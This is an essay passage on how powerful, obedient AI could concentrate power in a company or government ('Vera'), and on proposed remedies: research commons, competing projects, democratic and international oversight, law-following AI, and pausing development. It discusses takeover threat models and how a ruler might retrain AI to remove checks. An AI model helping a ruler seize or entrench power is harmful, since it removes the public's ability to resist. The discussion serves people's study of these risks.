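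In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) extends the argument to AI in public services such as healthcare. A hospital might use a program that puts you near the bottom of the waiting list for an operation and explains exactly why. The explanation may help you spot a mistake, but on Maas's view it doesn't end the developers' power over you, because you still can't make them change anything. Voluntary consultation has the same weakness if the developers can ignore what patients tell them. So Maas wants reforms to the surrounding laws and economic arrangements as well as to the software.

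These companies have much less power than Vera. They need employees and customers, and governments can regulate them, as the European Union has done with its rules for online platforms. Obedient AI could weaken these partial checks by letting companies manage with fewer employees and giving governments more reasons to depend on them.

### What the remedies would change

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, rejects rule by AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise". In *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that the United States has done well because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. He wants no government, company or AI system to have a monopoly on intelligence, even in the name of safety. His examples of the danger are the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy era and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. Both were responses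 to threats that were partly real, but he thinks they weren't worth the loss of freedom.

Those examples don't fully answer Herd, because neither communist spies nor terrorists could have killed most of humanity. But Barak also thinks we have to build AI in a way that distributes power from the start, because revolutionaries who concentrate power often promise to share it later and then don't. That will be difficult, since he expects the most capable systems to keep getting larger and more expensive.

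Wider access to AI would give more people the means to look after themselves and resist. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, so that a few companies don't decide who can work on the most advanced AI, though it doesn't call for openness regardless of the consequences. The commons would reduce those companies' power over researchers. It would protect the public from someone like Vera only if the shared AI could deter her from using hers against them. If hers were far better, other people might benefit greatly from their own AI and still be at her mercy.

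Cotton-Barratt suggests that several leading projects would compete for customers, which would make everyone else more capable, and that they could punish a project that behaved badly. But the projects could also join forces, like the three masters in Simpson's example, and people would still need their governments or their own AI to give them some control over the projects.

Democratic control would change who gives the orders. One version is to train AI to follow the law even when its commander tells it not to, which 80,000 Hours lists among the promising ideas. Such AI could take over the role of the soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd. It would also count as a check by Pettit's standard, because it would not depend on the ruler's own character. But it would stop working if the ruler could retrain the AI or rewrite the law. Legislators and independent auditors would need enough access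 to notice tampering and enough power to stop it. Giving all the oversight to the government could make things worse, since it would protect people from a takeover by a company but make a takeover by officials easier.

Democratic control in one country would also do little for people elsewhere. If American voters controlled an overwhelmingly powerful AI, Kenyans would be in the power of the American public instead of a dictator. Americans might use that power more kindly, but Kenyans would still have no vote. Cotton-Barratt thinks a large international coalition would be better than a single country, though still not fully legitimate without the support of the citizens it claimed to represent. Hamilton wants international institutions that could hold companies to account across borders. Another option is to build data centres in more democracies, so that one government couldn't cut everyone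 else off from AI.

If nobody built AI capable of taking over, this kind of power would not exist, and nobody would have to work out how to share it. Both cousin_it and Herd prefer this to putting a few people in charge. They would also accept AI that acted on good values instead of obeying particular people, but that would bring back Sparrow's objection to a friendly master. Holding back would give up, or at least delay, whatever such AI could have done for medicine and poverty. Countries that distrust one another would also have to hold back together, and would probably have to let inspectors into their data centres. Those inspectors would need real power too, but much less than Vera has, and governments could replace them if they abused it.
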